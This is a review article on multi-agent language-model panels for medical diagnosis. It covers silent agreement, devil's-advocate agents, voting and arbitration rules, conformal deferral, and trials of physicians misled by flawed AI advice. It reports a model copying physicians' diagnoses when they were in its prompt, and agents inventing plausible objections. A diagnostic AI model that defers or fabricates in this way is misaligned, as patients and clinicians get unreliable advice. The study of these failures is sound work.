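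The panel's final report scored higher than its main specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. The baseline was again a single role's opinion, while the final report drew on nearly five opinions and at least one round of review. The study did not test a single agent with the same amount of computation to draft and revise its own report.

The judge was also least reliable on the criterion that includes the diagnosis, where its scores differed from the physicians' by an average of 1.67 points on the three-point scale. The gains in report quality are therefore weak evidence that the panel made more correct diagnoses.

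Choosing a better model made a larger difference than changing the report format, and a better model did not necessarily use more tokens. With free-form reports, GPT-5.6-Sol's panels averaged 2.71 points and used 65,000 tokens per case. The next-best model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 2.54 points and used 207,000.

In November 2026, *STAGE-Med* compared a system that has no specialist roles against Multi-Agent Conversation on real hospital cases. STAGE-Med's accuracy was 20% higher in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 60%, and it used 57% fewer tokens. The result suggests that free discussion among doctor agents uses computation inefficiently, even where several agents help.

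*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares Doctorina, a multi-agent medical product, with GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, which the researchers ran in August 2026. Doctorina uses separate agents for jobs such as questioning the patient and writing the recommendation. Its doctor agent runs on o3, a 2025 model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of using several agents from that of using an older model.

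## Experiments with protocols that keep disagreement visible

A dissenting agent with the correct answer often gives way during consultation, so several teams have designed protocols to keep agents from agreeing too easily. Most report higher accuracy, though longer prompts and extra model calls may again explain part of the gain. The Grounded Debate Protocol, which required agents to state where they disagreed, exposed more contradictions but did not produce more correct answers.

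### An agent appointed to object

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, use the term "silent agreement" for when a panel settles on an answer without discussing it. They measured how often this happened in MedAgents and MDAgents on exam questions that a benchmark classes as hard. On MedQA, MedAgents reached 64.0% of its answers this way and MDAgents 61.0%.

The researchers call silence a dominant failure type because it accounted for 61.9% of MedAgents' wrong answers on MedQA and 90.7% on PubMedQA. But MedAgents was silent on 64.0% and 89.0% of all questions in those datasets, so its wrong answers were about as likely to be silent as its answers overall. The gap was larger for MDAgents on MedQA, where 68.1% of wrong answers and 61.0% of all answers were silent. Significance tests linked silence to error in both systems, but these shares suggest the link was weak.

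Their remedy is the Catfish Agent, named after a story in which a catfish keeps the sardines in a tank moving. How freely it can intervene depends on how difficult the coordinator rates the case.

| Grade | Who works on the case | What the Catfish Agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Coordinator alone | Reviews the draft answer and comments if it finds a serious gap |
| Intermediate | One panel of specialists | Joins the panel in a specialty the coordinator assigns, gives no initial diagnosis, and objects to weakly supported agreement |
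| Advanced | Several teams, one after another | Chooses its own role and moves between teams, whose members must answer its objections |

The prompt also sets the tone of each objection. If the agents begin to agree on the basis of little evidence, the Catfish Agent asks a mild, open question. If they reach a conclusion without good support, it asks pointed questions about their assumptions. If they agree quickly and uncritically, it challenges them directly. An intermediate discussion ends when two objections in a row fail to produce real disagreement, or when the panel runs out of rounds.

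Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on hard MedQA questions, using GPT-4o for every agent. The right-hand column covers only questions the coordinator graded as intermediate.

| Version | Correct answers | Settled in silence |
|---|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| Advises the coordinator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| Joins the discussion only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| Both, without instructions on tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
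| Both, with instructions on tone | 50% | 6 of 35 |

Accuracy rose substantially. The fall in silence is less informative, because an agent told to provoke replies will usually get some. The coordinator also graded the same questions differently from run to run, rating between 30 and 43 of them intermediate, so the silence figures cover different sets of questions.

Testing on hard questions favours a challenger. In an invented example, an objection corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. A panel that starts with 36 of 100 answers right would gain about 19 and lose about 4, while one that starts with 90 right would gain 3 and lose 9. The second panel is closer to one that handles routine cases, and ProbeGuard's counter-evidence probe had this problem on ordinary MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues do not report how many right answers the Catfish Agent overturned.

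AFlow, which automatically searches for a good sequence of prompts rather than relying on dissent, also did well on the same MedQA set, scoring 48% with GPT-4o. On hard questions from a general exam, it scored 38.4%, compared with 28.8% for the Catfish system.

In one printed case, a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant probably has a blood clot in her lung, and the coordinator chooses a CT scan of the lung arteries. The Catfish Agent objects that the radiation could harm the fetus, and the coordinator switches to the reference answer, a V/Q scan, which uses a radioactive tracer to compare air flow with blood flow. The agent's argument is doubtful because the fetus receives a low dose from either scan. A better-established reason to prefer the V/Q scan is the lower dose to the mother's breasts.

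In advanced cases, the Catfish Agent can also present itself as an expert, such as a senior oncologist with more than 20 years of experience. The other agents may then change their answers because of authority bias, the tendency to give more weight to who makes a claim than to the evidence for it. The study did not include a version with the same objections and no title, which would separate the effect of the title from that of the objections.

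### Specialists who may abstain

In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026), the specialists never read one another's work. The system, CAMP (Case-Adaptive Multi-agent Panel), has each specialist cast a separate vote on each diagnosis in a list of candidates.

The coordinator, acting as attending physician, first reads the hospital notes and accepts or rejects each candidate diagnosis. It then picks three specialists and tells each one which evidence to examine. For every candidate, each specialist votes to keep it, refuse it or stay neutral, and supplies a quotation from the notes, a confidence score and a reason. Neutral votes are meant for diagnoses outside a specialist's field. In one case, an addiction specialist agent abstained on whether a patient had a narrowed carotid artery, where a yes-or-no vote would have forced it to guess.

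A fixed rule, which the researchers call a router, then decides how to settle each candidate.

| Votes from the three specialists | Who decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three keep, or two keep and one neutral | The specialists | Accept |
| Three refuse, or two refuse and one neutral | The specialists | Reject |
| Two or three neutral | The attending physician | Its first judgement stands |
| At least one keep and at least one refuse | The attending physician, after reading the specialists' evidence | Accept or reject |

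In the last row, the prompt tells the attending physician to weigh the quality of the arguments instead of counting votes. In one case, two specialists rejected a diagnosis of mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the patient had no fever and the scan showed no abscess. The infectious disease specialist kept it because the breast was red and swollen. The attending physician correctly accepted the diagnosis, which a majority vote would have rejected, reasoning that fever and abscess tend to appear later.

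Lu and colleagues tested CAMP on 2,000 sets of notes from a Boston hospital, with the diagnoses masked. Each patient had 6 to 12 candidate diagnoses, of which one to three were correct. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The "majority vote" column gives the scores when several agents without specialist roles voted to keep or remove each candidate.

| Model | One reply | Majority vote | MedAgents | CAMP |
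|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 | 85.8 | 82.8 | 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 | 78.2 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0 | not tested | not tested | 91.3 |

CAMP clearly did best with GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest model. With Llama, it got the list of diagnoses exactly right for 67.10% of patients, compared with 66.55% for the majority vote. That is 11 more patients out of 2,000, but CAMP used about two and a half times as many tokens. With GPT-5.4, it got 20 more patients exactly right than a single reply did.

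These comparisons cannot show that the gain comes from handling disagreement well, because CAMP differs from the majority vote in its roles, its instructions about which evidence to examine, its neutral option and its arbitration. Replacing only the arbitration with a vote count would isolate the effect of arbitration, but Lu and colleagues reported neither that test nor how often the arbitrated decisions were correct. The mastitis case shows that a minority can win under this rule, but not how often the minority is correct.

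One experiment varied the number of specialists, using Llama and 200 patients. F1 rose from 64.8 with one specialist to 69.0 with three, then levelled off. The three-specialist score is far below the same model's 87.5 on the full set, so this subset may have been harder or scored differently.

CAMP also never passes a case to a human doctor. If all three specialists abstain, which in effect means the panel lacks the expertise, the system uses the first judgement of an agent that runs on the same model. The votes stay in the log, so a hospital could send such cases to a doctor instead, but the study did not test how well that would work.

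### When one specialist outweighs five

Most split panels decide by vote, which makes little sense if only one of the specialists works in the relevant field. In *MeDxAgent*, nine specialist agents and a general physician read the same conversation with a simulated patient, and each names three possible diagnoses. A selector agent, in the role of a senior physician, reduces the 30 suggestions to three. Its prompt forbids simple majority voting and states that one relevant specialist "outweighs five irrelevant ones".

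That instruction could easily lead the selector to defer to a specialist's title. The rest of the prompt guards against this by making the conversation the primary evidence, treating the general physician's opinion as an unbiased baseline, and allowing a diagnosis from an unrelated specialist if the conversation supports it. Under these instructions, a cardiologist's opinion should count for more when the patient has chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing, but the cardiologist's title alone should not add weight.

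But the selector decides which specialist is relevant, and it runs on the same model as the specialists. If its working diagnosis is already heart disease, it will find the cardiologist relevant and may then treat the cardiologist's agreement as confirmation. This problem is likely with autoimmune diseases, because they often first appear as a problem in one organ. *MeDxAgent*'s wrong answers on rheumatology cases were often heart, nerve or kidney diseases. The fixed list of nine specialties also omits infectious disease, the largest category of test cases at 11.1%. For those patients, the rule may have no relevant specialist to favour.

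A direct test of whether the selector defers to specialist titles would keep an opinion's wording fixed and change only the title attached to it. The study did not include this test or a comparison between the selector and a majority vote. It measured the effect of the whole group of specialists, using GPT-4o on 4,421 cases. Adding the specialists lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 51.1% in a simpler version of the system, but raised it from 55.7% to 57.4% in the full system, which also had a summariser, a medical knowledge base and an agent that looked for missing evidence.

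The researchers attribute the loss in the simpler system to agreement among the specialists. The system stops questioning the patient once its confidence in a diagnosis reaches 95%. When several specialists named the same disease, the selector's confidence rose, and the consultation ended before the system had enough evidence. In one printed run, the selector gave a diagnosis of a bile duct disease 95% confidence, partly because "multiple specialists agree". In the full system, another selector then compared the first selector's list of diagnoses with the knowledge base's suggestions and lowered the figure to 90%, so the questioning continued.

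### Altering a finding or arguing the opposite

Another way to challenge a consensus is to check whether the diagnosis depends on the evidence cited for it. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a teaching method in which a senior doctor asks a trainee how the diagnosis would change if a key finding were absent.

One agent picks specialists from a pool of 43 roles, and another lists three candidate diagnoses. For each candidate, the specialists identify the supporting findings and edit them. They can reverse a finding ("fever" becomes "no fever"), delete it, replace it, weaken it, intensify it or add a new one. The model then diagnoses the edited case, and the software calculates

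gap = | confidence in the original diagnosis − confidence in the diagnosis of the edited case |

Suppose the model is 80% confident that a patient has pneumonia. If the specialist deletes the fever and the model still diagnoses pneumonia, but with 50% confidence, the gap is 30 points, which shows that the fever mattered. The formula can mislead when the diagnosis changes. If deleting the X-ray finding makes the model switch to bronchitis with 80% confidence, the gap is zero, even though the X-ray finding decided the diagnosis. When the software selects which edits to show the panel, it partly corrects for this by also measuring how far the diagnosis moved. But in one printed run, deleting the findings that supported a lung injury changed the diagnosis, and the panel still dismissed those findings as uninformative because the gap was small.

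The specialists discuss the case using these results. If at least 75% agree, the system accepts their diagnosis. If they still disagree after the last round, a judge agent chooses among the three original candidates, so the system can reach an answer without any specialist changing its diagnosis. In the same printed run, the patient had fluid in his lungs eight days after surgery for a brain haemorrhage. The pulmonology agent first diagnosed acute respiratory distress syndrome, a lung injury, but then accepted the neurosurgery agent's argument that the brain damage had caused the fluid. The radiology agent still diagnosed the lung injury, with 98.6% confidence. The judge chose the neurosurgery agent's diagnosis, which was correct, and the radiology agent's dissent stayed in the log.

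The system had the highest average accuracy with all seven models tested. Its gain over one step-by-step reply ranged from 2.2% with m1, a small medical model, to 13.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the edited cases lowered accuracy more than removing any other component, from 43.3% to 23.3%. This shows the benefit of testing the evidence more directly than most designs do, but the result comes from 30 cases, so the difference is about six patients.

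The method seems to help stronger models less. On published case reports, editing the supposedly important findings lowered Llama's confidence in an unchanged diagnosis 85.3% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, the figure was 50.4%, about what random edits might produce. Some of the difference may arise because DeepSeek-R1 stated its own confidence, whereas the software took Llama's from the model's word probabilities. DeepSeek-R1's specialists also rarely changed their diagnoses during discussion.

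In *Dialectic-Med* (Lu and Su, 2026), a proponent agent diagnoses a medical image, an opponent looks for evidence against the diagnosis, and a mediator evaluates the objection and tells the proponent what to reconsider. The opponent names a feature that should be absent if the diagnosis is right, and a separate image model searches for the regions that best match it. For one chest X-ray, the proponent diagnosed pneumonia. The opponent pointed to a raised diaphragm on the left side, which suggests that part of the lung has collapsed, and the proponent changed its diagnosis to a collapsed lung.

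Lu and Su removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the percentages of correct answers with GPT-4o:

| Version | Chest X-ray questions | General radiology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.5 | 78.2 |
| No opponent | 67.0 | 72.9 |
| Opponent that argues in text only | 63.2 | 69.3 |
| One agent, step by step | 60.5 | 66.5 |

An opponent that argued without searching the image was worse than having no opponent. The researchers suggest that such an opponent invents plausible objections, which then spread. If so, an agent told to disagree also needs a way to check its objections against the patient's data.

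The size of the gain over a single agent is uncertain. In the main comparison, GPT-4o alone scored 65.0% on the chest X-rays and 74.3% on the radiology questions, well above the figures in the table. Against those baselines, the full system's lead falls from about 12 points to between 4 and 7, and the text-only debate does worse than one agent. The image search is also limited because it divides a fixed amount of attention among the regions of the image, so some regions rank highest even if the feature is absent. A strong objection may therefore mean only that one region matched less badly than the rest.

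### Conformal prediction

All the designs so far end with one answer. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can keep several, and the number it keeps shows whether the case needs a doctor. It works with any system that gives each possible answer a probability.

A hospital first runs the system on calibration questions with known answers and records the probability the system gave to each correct answer. Suppose there are 99 questions, and the hospital wants to keep the correct answer 90% of the time. It sorts the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that value is 15%, the system keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15% for a new patient.

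As long as new patients resemble the calibration cases, the set of diagnoses the system keeps will contain the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, even if the system is overconfident. If it often gave the correct diagnosis a probability of only 3%, the cut-off would drop to about 3%, and many sets would contain several diagnoses. A simple rule is to answer if only one diagnosis remains and defer otherwise.

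The 90% applies to all patients together, not separately to those whose cases the system answers. Suppose the system keeps a single diagnosis for 50 of 100 patients, and the correct answer is missing from 10 of the 100 sets. If all ten misses are among those 50 patients, the system is wrong on 20% of the cases it answers. ProbeGuard's cut-off instead directly limits the error rate among answered questions.

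*ConfAgents* uses conformal prediction to decide when to consult, so that only uncertain cases go to a panel. A cut-off set using known answers is a firmer basis for that decision than the complexity grade in MDAgents. But the method mainly reduces computation, and a case with a confident wrong answer would still not get a second opinion.

*Conformal Social Choice* applies the method to the panel's own conclusion. On general exam questions, it flagged 81.9% of the wrong unanimous answers at one setting, while a count of final votes would have flagged none. This figure doesn't measure how many correct answers the method also flagged, which matters because a rule that sent every question to a person would catch all the errors. Such a method makes the system more accurate on the questions it still answers by leaving out doubtful ones, without improving the agents' reasoning.

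### One split panel under three rules

The stroke patient with hospital-acquired pneumonia shows how these rules differ. The reference answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Suppose three specialists work separately, and the neurologist and pulmonologist choose *Streptococcus pneumoniae* while the microbiologist chooses *S. aureus*. All the votes and probabilities below are invented.

A majority vote returns the wrong answer, *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, and does not defer. A rule requiring unanimous initial votes would send the case to a doctor.

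Under CAMP, the specialists vote on each organism:

| Organism | Neurologist | Pulmonologist | Microbiologist | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus pneumoniae* | Keep | Keep | Refuse | Attending physician, on the evidence |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | Neutral | Refuse | Keep | Attending physician, on the evidence |
| *Haemophilus influenzae* | Neutral | Neutral | Refuse | Attending physician's first judgement |
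| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Specialists reject it |

The microbiologist can now prevail if it cites the day the pneumonia began and the attending physician recognises why that matters. If the attending physician overlooks what the other agents overlooked, the panel gives the wrong answer. CAMP also decides on each organism separately, so it could accept both of the first two, or neither. CAMP doesn't defer in any of these cases.

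A conformal rule needs probabilities, which the system can average across the specialists:

| Organism | Neurologist | Pulmonologist | Microbiologist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus pneumoniae* | 60% | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 25% | 35% | 60% | 40% |
| *Haemophilus influenzae* | 10% | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | 5% | 3% | 5% | 4% |

With the 15% cut-off, two organisms remain, and the system defers to a doctor. If the hospital asked for 95% coverage and the cut-off fell to 10%, three would remain. If it accepted 70% coverage and the cut-off rose to 42%, only *Streptococcus pneumoniae* would remain, and the system would give the wrong answer without calling a doctor.

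Suppose the specialists consult, and the microbiologist adopts the majority's answer but still gives *Staphylococcus aureus* a probability of 35%. The vote is then unanimous and wrong, but the average probability for *Staphylococcus aureus* drops only to about 32%, so with the same 15% cut-off the system would still defer. If consultation instead left all three specialists 90% sure of *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, no other organism could reach the cut-off, and the system would return the wrong answer. The method can detect a false consensus only if the specialists' probabilities still reflect some doubt, or if the calibration questions included enough confident errors to lower the cut-off.

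When the system defers, it gives the doctor two possible organisms instead of one. For this patient, that is enough to choose the first antibiotic, because the same drug can be used for both.

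## Studies with physicians

When a persona panel defers a case, the case goes to a physician. Physicians also disagree with one another, and a machine's advice can lead them to abandon a correct diagnosis. The usefulness of a panel's agreement in a hospital therefore depends partly on how often human specialists agree about the same patient and partly on how physicians respond to advice.

### How often specialists agree

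In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues at a Munich hospital measured agreement among oncologists. Doctors treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, over many years, so the evidence on whether a drug has stopped working may be spread over dozens of documents. For each of 100 patients, two of four oncologists separately answered the same five questions from the records. They agreed directly on 326 of the 500 questions, or 65.2%. Kappa was 0.69 on questions that a single record could answer and 0.57 on those that required combining several documents and dates.

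A senior haematologist settled another 143 questions, and the researchers excluded the remaining 31. In 39.2% of the settled disagreements, the two answers were equivalent or interchangeable, and in another 36.4% the difference had no clinical importance. Only 12 of the 143 were clinically significant.

These questions were about treatment history rather than diagnosis, but they give a rough human baseline. A persona panel that split on a third of such questions would be about as consistent as pairs of experts, and many of its splits might not matter to the patient. A rule that defers whenever two answers differ would therefore send a doctor many cases in which either answer would be acceptable. By this standard, near-total agreement looks stranger than frequent splits. After consultation, Nguyen Van and colleagues' Qwen panel was unanimous on 97% of English exam questions. The four-option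 format explains part of that, but the oncologists agreed far less often.

Moll and colleagues also tested a system that searches the records in planned steps, running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. It made errors on 57 of the 469 questions that remained. The experts had disagreed on 64 questions, not counting those where their answers were interchangeable. The rates were similar, but 33 of the system's errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the experts' disagreements. The same haematologist classified both sets and knew which answers came from the system, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, the gap is a reason not to accept a panel just because it disagrees with experts about as often as they disagree with each other.

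Answer keys based on expert opinion also contain mistakes. The haematologist reviewed the 115 answers in which the system differed from the experts' agreed answer, and found that the experts were wrong in 11 and that both answers were defensible in 39. Scoring those 50 answers as errors would have understated the system's accuracy.

On average, people disagree about chest X-rays roughly as often as AI models do, but there are large differences within these averages. *CheXthought* (2026) compares human readers with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5. The table gives the disagreement rate for each kind of pair.

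| Finding | Two people | A model and a person | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 31.8% | 32.3% | 33.8% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 37.6% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| No abnormality | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% |

The last row is worrying for a panel. The models agreed with one another about whether an X-ray was normal slightly more often than people did, but they differed from the human readers 44.1% of the time.

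### What pooling does for people

Doctors can be more accurate as a group than individually, even without conferring. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) analyzed answers to 1,572 teaching cases from 2,069 users of an online platform for physicians and medical students. About four in five users were students or doctors in training. Each user had independently submitted a ranked list of diagnoses, and the researchers formed random groups and merged their lists.

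One rule for combining doctors' ranked diagnoses gives a diagnosis 1 point for being first on a list, 1/2 for being second, 1/3 for being third, and so on. Suppose three doctors see a breathless patient. The first lists pulmonary embolism, then pneumonia. The second lists pneumonia, then heart failure. The third lists heart failure, pulmonary embolism and pneumonia. Pneumonia gets 1/2 + 1 + 1/3, or 1.83 points, and the other two get 1.5 each. Counting only first choices would give a three-way tie, which the lower-ranked choices break. Panels of personas that vote with a single answer letter discard those lower-ranked choices.

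Individual users had the right diagnosis among their top three 62.5% of the time. Merged lists, also cut to three diagnoses, included it about 75% of the time for groups of two, 80% for groups of five and 85.6% for groups of nine. Groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points when the researchers counted only each person's first choice and the group's first choice, so having longer lists to draw on doesn't explain the whole gain.

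Barnett and colleagues also looked at specialists working in their own field, such as cardiologists on heart cases. On 166 cases, the specialists were right 66.3% of the time, and individuals from other fields 63.9%. Merging the diagnosis lists of two non-specialists raised accuracy to 77.7%, and merging nine raised it to 85.5%. A second independent opinion added far more than a matching specialty did. However, these were teaching cases with the findings already laid out, and a specialist's advantage may lie partly in knowing which findings to look for.

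One of the researchers judged by hand whether each diagnosis matched the intended one, which a hospital could not do for every patient. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes a later pipeline that matches diagnoses using a standard medical vocabulary. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) found in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* that pooling also helped simulated groups of general practitioners.

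Pooling can fail when one doctor is much better than the rest. Kurvers and colleagues (2016) simulated groups using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. Each group took either the majority's answer or the most confident doctor's answer, two rules that the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* explains. Under both rules, the group beat its best member only if the doctors were similarly accurate. For example, if three independent doctors each judge a lump correctly 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If two of them are right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 74.4% of the time, which is worse than the best doctor alone.

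Personas on one model meet the condition about similar accuracy almost perfectly, but a mixed panel may include a much weaker model.

### When people see one another's answers

Discussion between people can also produce agreement without accuracy. In a 2011 experiment in Zurich, 144 students answered factual questions on topics such as geography and crime, estimating each answer five times. Between rounds, some students learned the group's average, some saw everyone's estimate, and some saw nothing. The answers of students who saw others' estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but their collective estimate did not improve.

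In an invented example, the true value is 100 and five people guess 40, 60, 80, 90 and 130, which average 80. If each then moves three-quarters of the way towards the average, the guesses run from 70 to 92.5. The average is still 80, but the range no longer includes the true value, and someone who saw only the second round would think the group had narrowed the answer down. Choi and colleagues' model of debating agents has the same feature.

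The students saw numbers but no arguments. The result also depends on a group's first estimates, because influence helps more when they are diverse or poor than when they are already good. Even so, the experiment gives hospitals a reason to collect each specialist's opinion before a meeting.

### An early comparison with clinicians

Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, tested whether discussion among GPT-4 agents could correct doctors' misdiagnoses. They used 15 published reports of misdiagnosis and one unpublished case, ending each at the point where the doctors had made their mistake. One agent, acting as a junior resident, proposed a diagnosis, a second argued against it, and a third recorded the discussion. Some versions added either a specialist or a senior doctor who looked for biases in the reasoning.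 The first agent then named the two most likely diagnoses.

The researchers ran each version five times on each case. The first diagnosis was wrong in every run. After discussion, the final two diagnoses included the right disease in 51 of 80 runs with three agents, 55 of 80 with the specialist and 61 of 80 with the senior doctor. Three physicians, each working alone on the same cases, named the right disease in 23 of 48 attempts.

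The result is mostly of historical interest. The prompt gave the first agent a habit of making quick assumptions, so the initial score of zero is not GPT-4's normal performance. The researchers picked cases that had already misled doctors, and some of the published reports may have been in the model's training data. Eighty runs on 16 cases are much weaker evidence than 80 separate patients would be. No version had GPT-4 reconsider its answer alone, and later work found that such reconsideration accounts for many changes of mind. The specialist added four correct answers, fewer than the ten added by a senior doctor with instructions about bias.

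### When the advice is wrong

A panel's unanimous errors do harm only if the physician accepts them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, suggests that many would. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

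Physicians offered sound ChatGPT advice on all six cases scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice on three of the six scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group did. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both were offered sound advice, the average difference of 14 points means a loss of about 28 points on the other three. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

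Experience only partly protects physicians from wrong AI suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

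Unanimity among personas may also make wrong advice more persuasive. No one has measured this directly, but citations offer a comparison because they also suggest that an answer has support. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions, then showed them answers from a system called CORA with its cited sources. The physicians judged whether any source supported each answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

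| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least one source appeared to support its answer and 65.8% of the time when none did. Apparent support was therefore a useful sign overall, but it was dangerous on the questions where CORA was wrong. Support was also not assigned at random, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

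Physicians also reject good advice. Medical Economics reports on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. One reason it gives is distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among highly trained experts. A useful warning would have to make physicians more sceptical of wrong answers without making them more sceptical of correct ones.

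### Showing physicians a panel's votes

Clinicians have rated answers written by personas, but no published trial appears to have shown physicians a persona panel's consensus or dissent and measured the effect on their diagnoses. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* recommends passing unresolved conflicts to a clinician, which is sensible but untested.

The most closely related trial is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour, averaged from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points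 higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

Averaging the ratings hides disagreement. Ratings of 90, 90 and 30 have the same average as three ratings of 70, but only the first set includes a model that rated the advice as probably wrong. The planted errors may also have been easier for the other models to catch than natural ones, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Physicians in the treatment group saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't show how much the traffic light contributed.

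In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), physicians saw disagreement only between themselves and one model, a customised GPT-4. The model marked where its diagnoses and the physician's agreed and differed, and criticised each diagnosis. Seventy physicians took part. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first, using conventional resources, scored 75% before consulting the model and 82% afterwards. The model alone scored 87%, and no group saw its diagnoses without the comparison, so the benefit may have come from the diagnoses rather than the comparison.

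The model also seems to have copied many of the physician's diagnoses when they were already in its prompt, though its list was supposed to be independent. Across the 58 cases examined, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% when the model did. A hospital that wants a panel of personas to check a doctor's diagnosis should therefore record the personas' initial votes before any prompt includes that diagnosis.

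Two other studies had doctors use several models or agents but did not test whether specialist personas agree. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that summarises a stroke patient's notes, follows guideline steps and picks one of four treatment categories. It has no specialist personas that could disagree. Twelve physicians chose the right treatment 88.6% of the time with the model's support and 73.1% without it, and junior doctors and non-specialists improved most.

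In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a real cancer team discussed 17 patients as usual, then saw recommendations from two small open models. The first-choice treatment matched the team's in 35% of cases for one model and 41% for the other. The team substantially improved its plan for one patient after reading in a model's output that a follow-up examination had not been done. Because the team saw the recommendations after its discussion, they could not influence its first opinion. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the team gave the recommendations more attention when the two models agreed.

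A direct test would randomise physicians to see a panel's final answer alone, its final votes or its initial votes. It would need enough cases where the panel is unanimous and wrong, because those are the cases where showing the votes could do harm.
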